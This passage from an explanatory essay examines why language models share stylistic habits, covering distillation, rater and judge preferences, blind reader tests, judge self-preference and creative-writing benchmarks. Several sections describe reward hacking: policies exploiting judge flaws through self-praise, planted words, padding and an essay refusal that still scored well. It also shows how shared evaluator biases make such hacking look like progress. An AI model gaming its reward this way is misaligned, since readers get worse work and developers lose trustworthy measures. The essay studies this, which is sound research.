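Karouzos and colleagues also tracked how the variety of Olmo 3's answers changed during training. One version of the model learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. After this stage, its answers had 62% less variety in meaning than the original model's, averaged over 15 tasks. A second version started from this one and learned from a broader set of examples, some written by three OpenAI models. It recovered part of the variety, and its answers ended the stage with 38% less than the original model's.

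Other versions skipped these examples and went straight to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of the original variety on average, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make answers more alike. But their training didn't reward creative writing. A model judge preferred their stories to the original model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for the two versions that had lost most of their variety.

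Olmo 3 shows that a model from one organisation can learn from the writing of several others. A tic like ChatGPT's goblins could spread the same way if another company trained a model on ChatGPT's answers. But Karouzos and colleagues measured variety and didn't trace particular phrases from one model to another.

Some habits are distinctive enough to hint at where a new model's training data came from. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) counted stock phrases in 200 answers from each of several models that developers use to generate training data. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B used numbered "Step" headings in every answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers. Developers can suppress these habits with a customised prompt. The phrase "voice barely above a whisper" would be a much worse clue because so many models already overuse it.

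Models can also pick up a style without training. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a model that took over another model's conversation shifted towards that model's style. When the researchers rewrote the earlier messages in a third model's style, the replies shifted towards the third model's style. Developers who generate training examples by showing one model another's text could therefore pass on both models' habits.

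### Raters with similar tastes

Different companies' models could pick up the same habits from human raters if raters tend to like the same things. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for such preferences in scientific English. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 complete 9,853 medical abstracts from the first half of each. One version had only learned to predict text, and the other had also gone through later training stages, including training on preferences. "Nuanced" occurred 0.6 times per million words in the first version's text and 51.4 times in the second's.

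To test whether people like such words, Juzek and Ward showed raters 30 pairs of abstracts of similar content and length. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words that had become more common and the other contained few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters. After excluding careless responses, they found that raters chose the abstract with more of the words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons.

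That is a small preference, but training can enlarge it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096. For training with a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This policy multiplies the odds of the preferred abstract by $e^{0.096/\beta}$, which is about 2.6 when β is 0.1 and about 120 when β is 0.02. Real training may stop well short of this policy, but the calculation shows how a preference too weak for most raters to notice can become an obvious habit.

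The result for "nuanced" fits the explanation badly. The word had the largest increase of any, but raters chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". Juzek and Ward noticed this after the experiment and suggest that the word may have stood out as typical of AI. The two Llama versions also differ in ways other than preference training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that training.

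Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) extended the work to six model families in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*. They identified overused words such as "additionally" and "strategy" and estimated how much preference training contributed. This study also used medical abstracts, so it is unknown how far the result applies to the vocabulary of fiction.

### Why familiar text wins ties

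Raters at different companies don't need to share a liking for particular words if they all prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \varepsilon(x)$$

The middle term is higher for text that the model before feedback training was already likely to write, and α measures how much raters like such text. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

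$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If several stories are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a model has three equally good ways to open a story and uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The most common opening's share rises to 66% when γ is 2 and to 92% when γ is 5.

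To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. It tended to be, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the model they used to measure typicality. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, so some of this apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for better answers.

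This theory could explain why models from different companies share habits even if the companies hire different raters. Models that learned from similar text should tend to produce similar openings, and raters who like familiar text would reinforce those openings at every company. The theory would also explain why the shared habits are so conventional.

This explanation fits goblins less well, since they are not an especially predictable metaphor. It also may not apply to model judges. In the experiment comparing reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, the judge preferred the reasoning models' stories, which were less predictable.

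### Learning from similar judges

Similar judges could also give models the same habits. Olmo 3's developers used some preference pairs that a GPT model had judged, so one company's judge can affect another organisation's model. Claude's high ratings for GPT-5's prose suggest that judges from different companies favour some of the same styles.

Judges may also be less sensitive than people to differences in taste. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that the scores of language models and reward models matched human ratings less well when the raters disagreed. If each judge produces a single ranking where people disagree, and the judges' rankings are alike, policies trained with different judges could still develop similar styles. Jiang and colleagues didn't train any policies to test this.

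Qiu and colleagues provide some evidence on when models become alike. They compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3, another open model, at matching stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning gave each model its own formatting and stock openings and closings. Preference training then made the content of their answers more similar, reducing the distance between the answers' embeddings from 0.252 to 0.172. A final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards reduced the distance only slightly further, to 0.164. Similar judges could explain the large drop, but so could similar raters or prompts. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so they may share much of their training data.

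### Which habits have a demonstrated cause?

| Habit | Evidence that reinforcement learning caused it |
|---|---|
| Planted words and self-praise (CHERRL) | Demonstrated: researchers added the reward and compared policies trained without it |
| "Galactic" in almost every story | Strong: it took over stories for unrelated prompts in a run with a known reward |
| Goblins and gremlins | Strong: the reward favoured them and they spread during training, but there was no run without the reward |
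| "Nuanced" and similar words | Indirect: they became more common after several stages that included preference training |
| "Not X, but Y" | Plausible only |
| "Voice barely above a whisper" | Plausible only |

Llama's developers trained it directly on preference pairs, so the preference training behind "nuanced" wasn't strictly reinforcement learning. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) considers human feedback the most likely cause of "not X, but Y", but calls this an inference because it didn't compare models before and after such training. It also points to the construction's popularity in advertising copy and motivational posts, which models train on in large quantities.

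The habits with the best evidence each belong to one company or one experiment. Nobody has yet separated the possible causes of the phrases that most models share. Researchers could start by training models from two families against each of two judges, then measuring the stylistic habits of the four resulting models. Shared judges would be a likely cause if the new habits grouped by judge, while the models' earlier training would matter more if they grouped by family.

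## Does judge-favoured prose exploit a flaw, or is it what most readers like?

Tracing a model's habit to its training doesn't show whether the habit is a fault. If training amplifies raters' slight preference for certain words, the model may be giving readers what they want. One view is that judges reward features no reader values, so a policy that learns those features is exploiting a mistake. The other is that judges have learned popular taste fairly accurately, and the writers and critics who complain are objecting to that taste.

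The best evidence that most readers like judge-favoured prose comes from blind tests, in which readers choose between texts without knowing who wrote them. In most of these tests, lay readers choose the machine's text slightly more often.

### Which text do readers choose when they don't know the author?

On 9 March 2026, The New York Times published a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson with five pairs of short passages. Ludditus's blog post *I might not be human, after all* explains that readers picked the passage they preferred and did not have to guess which one a machine wrote. SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* reports that 54% of more than 86,000 people preferred the machine's passages, although the human authors included Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin.

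Another blog post, *AI or Humans?* (2026), objects that Claude chose the human passages, that some aren't especially good and that one is easy to recognise. FlowingData, a site about statistics, points out that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence. The small number of pairs is also a problem. If readers split evenly on four pairs and favoured the machine 70 to 30 on the fifth, its average share would be 54%. One weak human passage could therefore explain the result, though chance can't with so many readers.

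Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used many more pairs and compared lay readers with experts. They hired 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. The 28 writers, as expert readers, and 516 college-educated lay readers then chose the better-written passage in each pair. The writers never judged their own work.

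The published odds ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. Each one divides the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so for a share *p* of choices that went to the machine,

$$\text{odds ratio} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

If readers choose the machine's passage 70% of the time, the ratio is about 5.4. The shares below come from this formula for prompted models and from the paper's estimates for fine-tuned models.

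| Readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.13 (about 27% chose the machine) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Lay readers | 1.82 (about 57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Experts clearly rejected the prompted models' prose, while lay readers leaned towards it. At least for these models, this is the result to expect if judges favour what most readers like.

But the lay readers hardly agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.08 for quality, so two of them judging the same pair agreed only about 55% of the time. The experts' kappa was 0.41, or agreement at least 70% of the time. The 57% lay majority is therefore an average over people who often disagreed, and "what most readers like" makes their taste sound more uniform than it was. Training could still turn their slight preference into a habit in the model's writing, as it may have done with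 stock words that raters favoured.

Other tests had similar results. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes an experiment in which 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. With only three stories of each kind, the choice of stories could account for differences of that size.

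The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a test with more committed readers. According to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, he and three other established authors each wrote a story on the same subject, and ChatGPT 5 wrote four more. Most of the 964 people who rated the stories were Lawrence's fans, and three of the four top-rated stories were ChatGPT's. This suggests that a preference for AI-written stories isn't limited to people who seldom read fiction.

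### What happened when the style changed

Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained each copy to write the excerpts from their descriptions, using supervised training with no judge or reward. They left out the passages that the human writers had imitated.

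As the table shows, the experts preferred the machine's passages after fine-tuning. They didn't know which passages were the machine's, so their earlier objection can't have been to machine writing as such. They seem to have disliked the way the prompted models wrote. Among those models' passages, the ones that the detection program Pangram scored as more machine-like did worse with the experts, and the density of clichés explained 16.4% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés explained 1.3%, which was not statistically significant.

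Lay readers chose the machine's writing more often after fine-tuning, with its share rising from about 57% to 70%. This is more of a problem for the second view, because readers who liked the prompted models for their mannerisms should have liked the fine-tuned model less. Lay readers also hadn't penalised machine-like prose before fine-tuning. It seems more likely that they tolerate the usual machine style than that they want it, and that they prefer an imitation of an accomplished author when offered one.

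The comparison isn't exact. The fine-tuned model imitated 30 authors instead of 50, all the fine-tuned passages came from GPT-4o, and Chakrabarty and colleagues never directly compared fine-tuned passages with prompted ones. Learning from an author's books may also have improved the writing in many ways besides reducing clichés. Still, the comparison shows that a developer doesn't necessarily have to choose between pleasing experts and lay readers.

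### Whose taste do Reddit votes record?

Developers who want a judge to learn popular taste need many examples of readers' preferences. LitBench, a story benchmark, takes them from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members write stories from prompts and others vote for the ones they like. Fein and colleagues built 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs from these votes.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove several distortions. Every story had at least 10 votes, and the winner had to lead by a clear margin. The winner also had to be the later of the two stories, so that its lead couldn't come from having been on the site longer. The longer story had won in 65.25% of the remaining pairs, so they dropped pairs until wins were balanced between longer and shorter stories. A reward model trained without that last step strongly preferred the longer story.

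A scalar reward model and a generative judge that only named the winner, both specially trained, each agreed with the votes 78% of the time, against 73% for the best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training a generative judge to explain its choice before naming the winner lowered its accuracy to 72%. A judge can therefore learn this audience's taste reasonably well, which supports the view that judge-favoured prose is what most readers like.

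The audience is narrow, though. An earlier version of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) notes that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. The votes come from the smaller group who visit a forum for short stories written to prompts, and the stories in the test set average 550 words. Humour, posting time, an author's reputation and the behaviour of other voters can all affect the totals. A reader choosing a novel may want something different from what does well in that setting.

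Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs to see what the voters liked. Winning stories often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. Many losing stories felt dry, and some were hard to finish because of a confusing plot or strange diction. In a separate statistical analysis, a sudden shift from despair to hope counted slightly against a story. These voters don't appear to like obscurity or unearned comfort, so a judge that rewards either hasn't learned to do so from them.

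The same taste doesn't carry over well to other readers. Fein and colleagues tested their best reward model on five sets of pairs from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, many of which pair machine drafts with edited versions. It was right 66.8% of the time on one set and between 47.2% and 53.8% of the time on the other four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. One of those four came from LM Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. So even two groups of online voters may have different preferences, although the kinds of text also differ.

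### Can a judge of human stories judge machine stories?

The LitBench votes are between stories written by people, most of them posted before ChatGPT existed, but during training a judge scores only stories written by the model being trained. To test whether this difference matters, Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. For each prompt, they took the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest, and 46 crowd workers from the United States and Britain compared them, with 10 to 13 judging each pair.

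Shown the stories that the reward model ranked highest and lowest out of 64, the workers chose the highest-ranked one 56.4% of the time. That is above chance, but one would expect the clearest differences between the top and bottom of a ranking. The earlier version of the paper also reports that the best off-the-shelf judge did no better than chance on these machine-written stories.

Perhaps GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories so alike that the best are barely better than the worst. The crowd workers may also have had different tastes from Reddit's voters. A third possibility is that the judges match readers' taste among human stories but not among machine ones, which would support the view that judge-favoured prose exploits a flaw. Haim, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts*, likewise found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had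 difficulty matching human ratings of creativity. Both models are now old, and newer judges may do better.

### Which exploits would no reader defend?

Some of these habits are clearly bad, and no survey of readers is needed to show it. The policy that refused to write an essay still ranked high for creative writing, and some text that scores well on WritingBench is unreadable. A person waiting for a comforting message would not want an attached analysis of how comforting it is. No plausible account of popular taste makes these good answers, so they are the strongest evidence that a policy can exploit a real flaw in the judge.

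Length is less clear-cut. Some cat owners might like having four farewell cards to choose from, and some people enjoy a bonus joke. When Jia and colleagues had people compare the scalar-trained and pairwise-trained policies, most comparisons showed no clear difference, so the results don't show that readers in general dislike the extra material.

Lush description, openly stated themes and last-page reconciliations are even harder to call flaws, because many successful novels have all three. A judge that rewards them may be favouring what many people enjoy. The nonsense that GPT models rated highly looks similar on the surface, but nobody has asked lay readers to rate it blind, so the tests of ordinary machine prose can't be used to defend it.

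The stories full of "galactic" don't fit either view neatly. A reader might enjoy any one of them, but readers wouldn't want a space adventure in response to nearly every prompt. A reward based on real human preferences was enough to produce this, because it didn't account for how often the policy used the same idea.

Both views could therefore be right about the same training run. A rising score may reflect readers' taste until overoptimisation sets in, after which the judge's preferences no longer match human choices.

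### How much does the author's name matter?

Critics who complain about AI prose usually know or suspect that a machine wrote it, which affects their judgement. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, measured this effect using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a French book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. They paired English translations of 30 of the retellings with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. For each pair, 556 people and 13 language models chose the passage that better matched the style.

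| Labels shown | People who chose GPT-4's text | Models that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and models' choices by 34.3. The texts were identical, so the labels caused these shifts. The shift in people's choices was larger than their preference for GPT-4's text when there were no labels.

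The labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so some of the effect could have come from Queneau's fame. But when Haverals and Martin retested the models, using the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" instead, the bias was about as large. They didn't report the same check for people.

When the texts were unlabelled, the 13 judges favoured GPT-4's text no more than people did, which counts against the idea that models are especially biased towards machine prose. However, the test measured how well a text matched a style, not how good the writing was, and GPT-4 had not been trained against these judges.

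Other research confirms the bias in people. PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* covers a project with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) summarises the finding that people judge the same text less authentic and less enjoyable when they believe AI was involved.

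People's behaviour can differ from their ratings. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) labelled a short story as human or AI work for 654 participants, then asked how much money and effort they would spend to finish reading it. In *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories*, they report that most participants invested the same amount whichever label they saw. A low rating for fiction labelled as AI work may therefore partly reflect disapproval of AI, and a developer who used such ratings as a reward would be training on that disapproval.

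Suspicion of AI authorship can have a similar effect without any label. In May 2026, Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove" won the Caribbean section of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The judges called its language "precise yet richly evocative", according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. Scroll.in reports that Nabeel S. Qureshi, a writer and researcher, then pointed to parts of the story as typical of ChatGPT.

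Granta magazine had put the story online. Its publisher, Rausing (2026), showed it to Claude, which replied that a person had almost certainly not written it unaided. Rausing left the question open and warned that such criticism might reflect AI bias. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, instead interviewed the regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation was satisfied that the winners had not used AI to write their stories. Nazir later won the overall prize.

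The dispute is a reason not to treat "sounds like AI" as a measure of quality, because experienced judges saw fine prose in the same sentences that other readers took for machine output. It also shows the limits of detection software. Kejera (2026) recounts in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that Pangram flagged Nazir's story, and argues that such tools are biased against writers of "non-standard" English. Pangram misclassified no human passages in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, but the writers of those passages all lived in the United States.

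Simbarashe Kundizeza, the winner of the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing, faced a similar accusation of using AI. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the organisers cleared the winner, and that some people asked whether such accusations unfairly target Black authors. If developers penalised every style that readers associate with AI, they could also penalise styles that human writers use.

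### What would tell the two views apart?

The blind tests compare finished commercial models with people. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of those models' style came from judges, so the tests can't show whether training against a judge made readers like the stories more. A developer could test that directly by saving the policy at regular intervals during training and having lay readers do blind comparisons of each saved version's stories with the starting model's, written from the same prompts.

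| Readers' preference for the trained policy | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Rises with the reward to the end | The judge has learned these readers' taste |
| Rises, then falls while the reward keeps rising | The judge follows their taste only up to a point |
| Never rises | The judge rewards features that these readers don't value |

Expert readers should judge the same pairs as lay readers. If lay approval rises while expert approval falls, the two groups disagree about taste, and the judge's preferences match those of lay readers. If both fall, the judge's preferences can't be defended as a matter of taste.

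The test needs a lot of readers because the preferences are weak. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true preference of 55% from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} = 784$$

independent comparisons for each saved version. They should cover hundreds of prompts, since the quiz in The New York Times shows how little a huge number of readers helps when there are only five pairs.

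Reading speed may also matter. Visitors to a public leaderboard such as LM Arena can vote without finishing either answer, so their votes may largely reflect first impressions. A judge trained on those votes could predict them accurately and still reward openings that impress readers only at first. To check, a researcher could ask some readers to vote at once and others to read to the end and describe what happened before voting. If the preference for ornate stories disappears in the slower group, quick reading was helping those stories.

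Some evidence already suggests that haste isn't the whole explanation. Chakrabarty and colleagues required every reader to justify each choice in two or three sentences with evidence from the text, and lay readers still tended to prefer the prompted models' writing. But the passages were at most 450 words, too short to show whether a story's ending contradicts its middle, so the slower test would need complete stories.

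Repetition should be tested separately, because someone who enjoys one story about a lighthouse keeper named Elias may enjoy the tenth less. A researcher could give each reader 20 stories by one model, shuffled so that every story comes first for some readers and last for others. If the same story gets lower ratings when it comes last, repetition has made readers like it less. Readers may tire of any author, so another group should read 20 stories by one human writer. A steeper fall in ratings for the model would mean that readers liked its style only when they had read little of it.

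## What goes wrong when one model family both rewards and ranks the writing?

Tests with hundreds of readers are slow, so developers often use another language model to check whether training has improved a policy's stories. If that model shares the training judge's errors, stories that exploit those errors get higher scores from both models, and reward hacking looks like progress. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve the problem, as Su's false jump in accuracy on unseen questions showed.

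Suppose training raises a policy's score from its training judge by 2 points out of 10. Better writing accounts for 0.4 points of the gain, and the judge's biases account for the other 1.6. An evaluator that has a fraction λ of the same biases will report a gain of

$$\Delta S = \Delta r_{\text{true}} + \lambda\,\Delta B = 0.4 + 1.6\lambda$$

With some invented values of λ, this gives:

| Evaluator | λ | Reported gain | Share of the gain that survives |
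|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge, new prompts | 1 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Another model from the same family | 0.75 | 1.6 | 80% |
| A model from a different family | 0.25 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Readers with none of these biases | 0 | 0.4 | 20% |

Now suppose that the biases grow by the same amount but the stories get 0.3 points worse. Readers' scores fall, but scores from the model in the same family still show a gain of 0.9, and scores from the model in a different family show a gain of 0.1.

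A developer who switches to an evaluator from a second model family and sees a smaller gain still can't tell how much of the improvement is real. If the second evaluator measures a gain of 0.8, that could be entirely better writing, entirely a bias that both families share, or any mixture of the two. The real improvement is at most 0.8, provided that the new evaluator doesn't underrate the policy's new style.

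### Do judges favour their own family?

The problem in the table doesn't depend on judges preferring their own family's writing, because two models can both overrate closing compliments without that preference. But self-preference would make it worse if the policy belongs to the judge's family or was trained on its answers.

The 2024 post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, on research by Panickssery and colleagues, reported that leading models favoured their own text over text by people and other models, and gave evidence that they did so because they could recognise it as their own.

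Later researchers questioned how much of this was bias, since a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, criticise earlier studies for confusing bias with real differences in quality, and for assuming that models and people use a rating scale in the same way. Suppose a judge gives its own stories 8.5 on average where people give them 6.5, and gives other models' stories 7.8 where people give them 6.0. It overrates its own stories by 2 points and the other models' stories by 1.8, so only 0.2 points are self-preference.

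*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a 2026 conference paper, found that a judge can also seem to favour itself when it can't solve the problem. Such a judge is likely to accept wrong answers, whoever wrote them, and its own wrong answers are always to problems it failed. The researchers compared how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's answers in the same situation. After this correction, only 51% of the earlier examples of apparent self-preference remained.

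The correction relies on knowing which answers are wrong, so it doesn't transfer easily to stories. EQ-Bench's *Judgemark*, an older test of how well models judge creative writing, has a measure better suited to fiction. It predicts the score a judge should give its own writing and reports the deviation from that prediction as self bias. Family bias is the same measure for related models, such as Claude Opus scoring Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. EQ-Bench advises treating both figures with caution because there were only 19 pieces per model. Neither figure counts towards a judge's overall Judgemark score, so a judge could favour its family and still rank high.

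### Recognition, familiar style or shared opinions

A commenter on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggested a cause of this favoritism that doesn't involve recognition. A model that grades its own answer to a subjective question will tend to agree with it because it would have answered the same way, as would a person who graded their own answer on another day. In fiction, a model that prefers stories to end in reconciliation will write that ending and then give it a high mark.

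Judges might also prefer a familiar style, regardless of who wrote the text. This is hard to separate from recognition, because a model would presumably recognise its own text by its style. A researcher could at least separate both from shared opinions by having another model reword the judge's stories. If the judge still favoured them, it would be responding to the plots and images rather than the wording.

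The cause matters for training. If judges reward only text they recognise as their own, a policy from another family has little to gain. If they reward a style or a set of opinions, any policy can earn higher scores by learning to write as the judge would.

The evidence from creative writing doesn't clearly favour any of these explanations. One judge preferred reasoning models' less predictable stories, which counts against the idea that judges simply prefer familiar text. Haverals and Martin's judges marked down GPT-4's passages when the labels were correct but not when there were no labels, so they may not have recognised machine text without labels. However, most of those judges weren't GPT-4, so few were judging their own writing.

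### How EQ-Bench judges creative writing

EQ-Bench's creative writing leaderboard has used Claude models as judges. It switched from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and has warned that scores from different judges aren't directly comparable. For the third version, *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, while Surge AI, a company with a rival leaderboard, names Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It's therefore worth checking which judge gave a score before quoting it. For a policy trained on rewards from a Claude model, any of these judges would belong in the second row of the table above.

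The judge first marks each story against a rubric, which gives the model a provisional rating. The judge then compares the model's stories with those of similarly ranked models to determine the final rating. The prompts ask for things models do badly, such as humour, romance and unusual narrators, because the judge could no longer tell the best models apart on the previous version.

EQ-Bench cuts outputs to 4,000 characters to limit length bias. Many of the prompts ask for 1,000 words, or roughly 5,500 characters, so the cut would remove the last quarter of such a story. The cut doesn't seem to apply to the rubric marks, since the judge in *Sample Outputs* quotes the last line of a story that is longer than the limit. If it applies to the comparisons, a policy could rise in the ranking by writing strong openings, even if its endings are careless.

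The comparison instructions are also meant to counter a taste for ornate prose. The criteria include using coherent metaphors and avoiding "show-offy vocab maxxing" and "poetic overload". They should help if the judge can detect these faults, but a judge that assigns a meaning to every strange image may not flag a nonsensical metaphor as gratuitous.

Such a criterion can have little effect on the overall score. EQ-Bench gives two complete sets of marks for stories by an early GPT-4, and in both, the overall score matches a plain average of 22 marks, each out of 20, with the nine marks for faults reversed. Two of those nine are "Purple Prose" and "Overwrought". If ornate writing raised both by 10 marks, the story would lose about 4.5 points out of 100. If it also raised the marks for imagery, elegance and emotional engagement by four each, the story would regain 2.7 points.

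The judge may also fail to detect overwrought prose. It gave two stories the same scores, 5 for purple prose and 4 for being overwrought. One is a fairly plain chapter about a mining engineer from Mars. In the other, the narrator calls a darkroom her temple and feels a "strange, electric energy" that makes her skin tingle.

EQ-Bench acknowledges that it doesn't control for a judge preferring its own outputs, and it tells readers that nothing replaces looking at the writing themselves. *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* also lists possible biases for or against cheerful stories, against models that lean towards erotica, and towards the judge's own taste in style and content.

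Surge AI reports that expert writers agreed with EQ-Bench's scoring as little as 43% of the time. Guessing between two texts would give 50% agreement. But "as little as" suggests that 43% was the worst result, and Surge AI has an interest in making its rival look bad.

### A small model with a score above 92%

Training against a model judge can produce a real gain. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Chinese greetings, such as good wishes for the New Year or a new car. They report "excellence rates" above 92%.

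The training judge's instructions came from a contest between two models. One wrote bad greetings that were hard to spot, and the other, the detector, tried to identify them. Each revised its strategy after its failures, and a third component used labelled greetings to correct the detector. The resulting judge gave each greeting a 1 or a 0, which GRPO used as the reward.

Three evaluators then assessed the trained policy: the training judge, people, and a separate framework in which some agents argued for and against each greeting and others decided. Wei and colleagues used that framework to train a different reward model, but not to reward this policy.

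| Greetings | Stage | Training judge | Separate framework | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular festivals | Before training | 56.0% | 59.2% | 57.6% |
| Popular festivals | After training | 96.6% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| Ordinary occasions | Before training | 52.8% | 47.6% | 53.8% |
| Ordinary occasions | After training | 93.4% | 91.0% | 92.4% |

With the training judge as evaluator, the policy gained 40.6 points on both sets. With people as evaluators, it gained 37.4 and 38.6 points, which is 92% and 95% as much. This is good evidence that the policy's greetings improved by these readers' standards.

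The human evaluation was only partly independent of the reward. Wei and colleagues kept the 22 raters, who were employees and graduate interns, separate from the research team. But the raters applied the researchers' own rubric, and the protocol doesn't mention hiding which model wrote each greeting. The name "excellence" also overstates the measure, since a greeting needs only a weighted average of 2 on a scale from 1 to 3, which the rubric calls "acceptable".

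The training judge made errors that the policy could have exploited. Its published accuracy figures imply that, on a test set of 1,000 popular and 1,000 unpopular greetings, it accepted about 267 of the unpopular ones. The separate framework accepted about 127. Perhaps the policy didn't train long enough to find the judge's weaknesses. The settings imply a run of only about 500 steps, and self-praise took almost that long to spread in the CHERRL experiments.

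Flourishes may also do less harm in greetings than in stories. Wei and colleagues give the example of a wish that someone's surgery will be as gentle as a spring breeze. The agent looking for strengths praised the metaphor, while the agent looking for faults objected that it made light of the operation. Such flourishes are normal in greetings, and there is no plot for them to obscure, so the result can't show that a similar judge would be safe for training on short stories.

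### How much of a verdict do the criteria explain?

A developer might try to separate reward from evaluation by giving one model a different rubric for each. This can work only if the rubric largely determines the model's verdict.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues tested this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), using 500 difficult requests from the Arena-Hard benchmark rather than fiction. Each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers tried to predict the verdict from the marks on those five criteria, first with a weighted sum and then with a formula that let the marks interact. The table shows the share of the variation in verdicts that the marks didn't explain.

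| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The criteria weren't very distinct either. Most pairs had a rank correlation above 0.93, so a judge that ranked a model high for style nearly always ranked it high for correctness. Replacing one of these criteria with another might hardly change the ranking.

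The unexplained part could be random noise or a consistent preference missing from the rubric, and a policy can exploit only the preference. When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which combine many comparisons into one ranking, the five criteria explained all the variation. They argue that the conversion hides real uncertainty, but it may also have averaged out a lot of harmless noise.

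These judges are old, and newer ones may follow a rubric more closely. EQ-Bench's judge can at least single out one fault. In the darkroom story, it rated weak dialogue 18 out of 20 and every other fault 8 or lower. Its explanation was that the couple's conversation was mostly missing.

### Why a panel from several families isn't fully independent

A panel of judges from several families reduces the influence of any one judge. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a benchmark that uses a panel of language models to grade short stories. If one judge in a panel of five gives its own family's stories an extra point, their average score rises by 0.2 points, or by 0.1 in a panel of ten. But if every judge gives ornate prose an extra half point, the average rises by half a point however large the panel is.

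How much a panel improves accuracy also depends on how independent its judges are. Suppose five judges were each right 73% of the time, like the best ready-made judge on LitBench. Their majority vote would be right 87% of the time if their errors were unrelated, but only 73% of the time if they all made the same errors.

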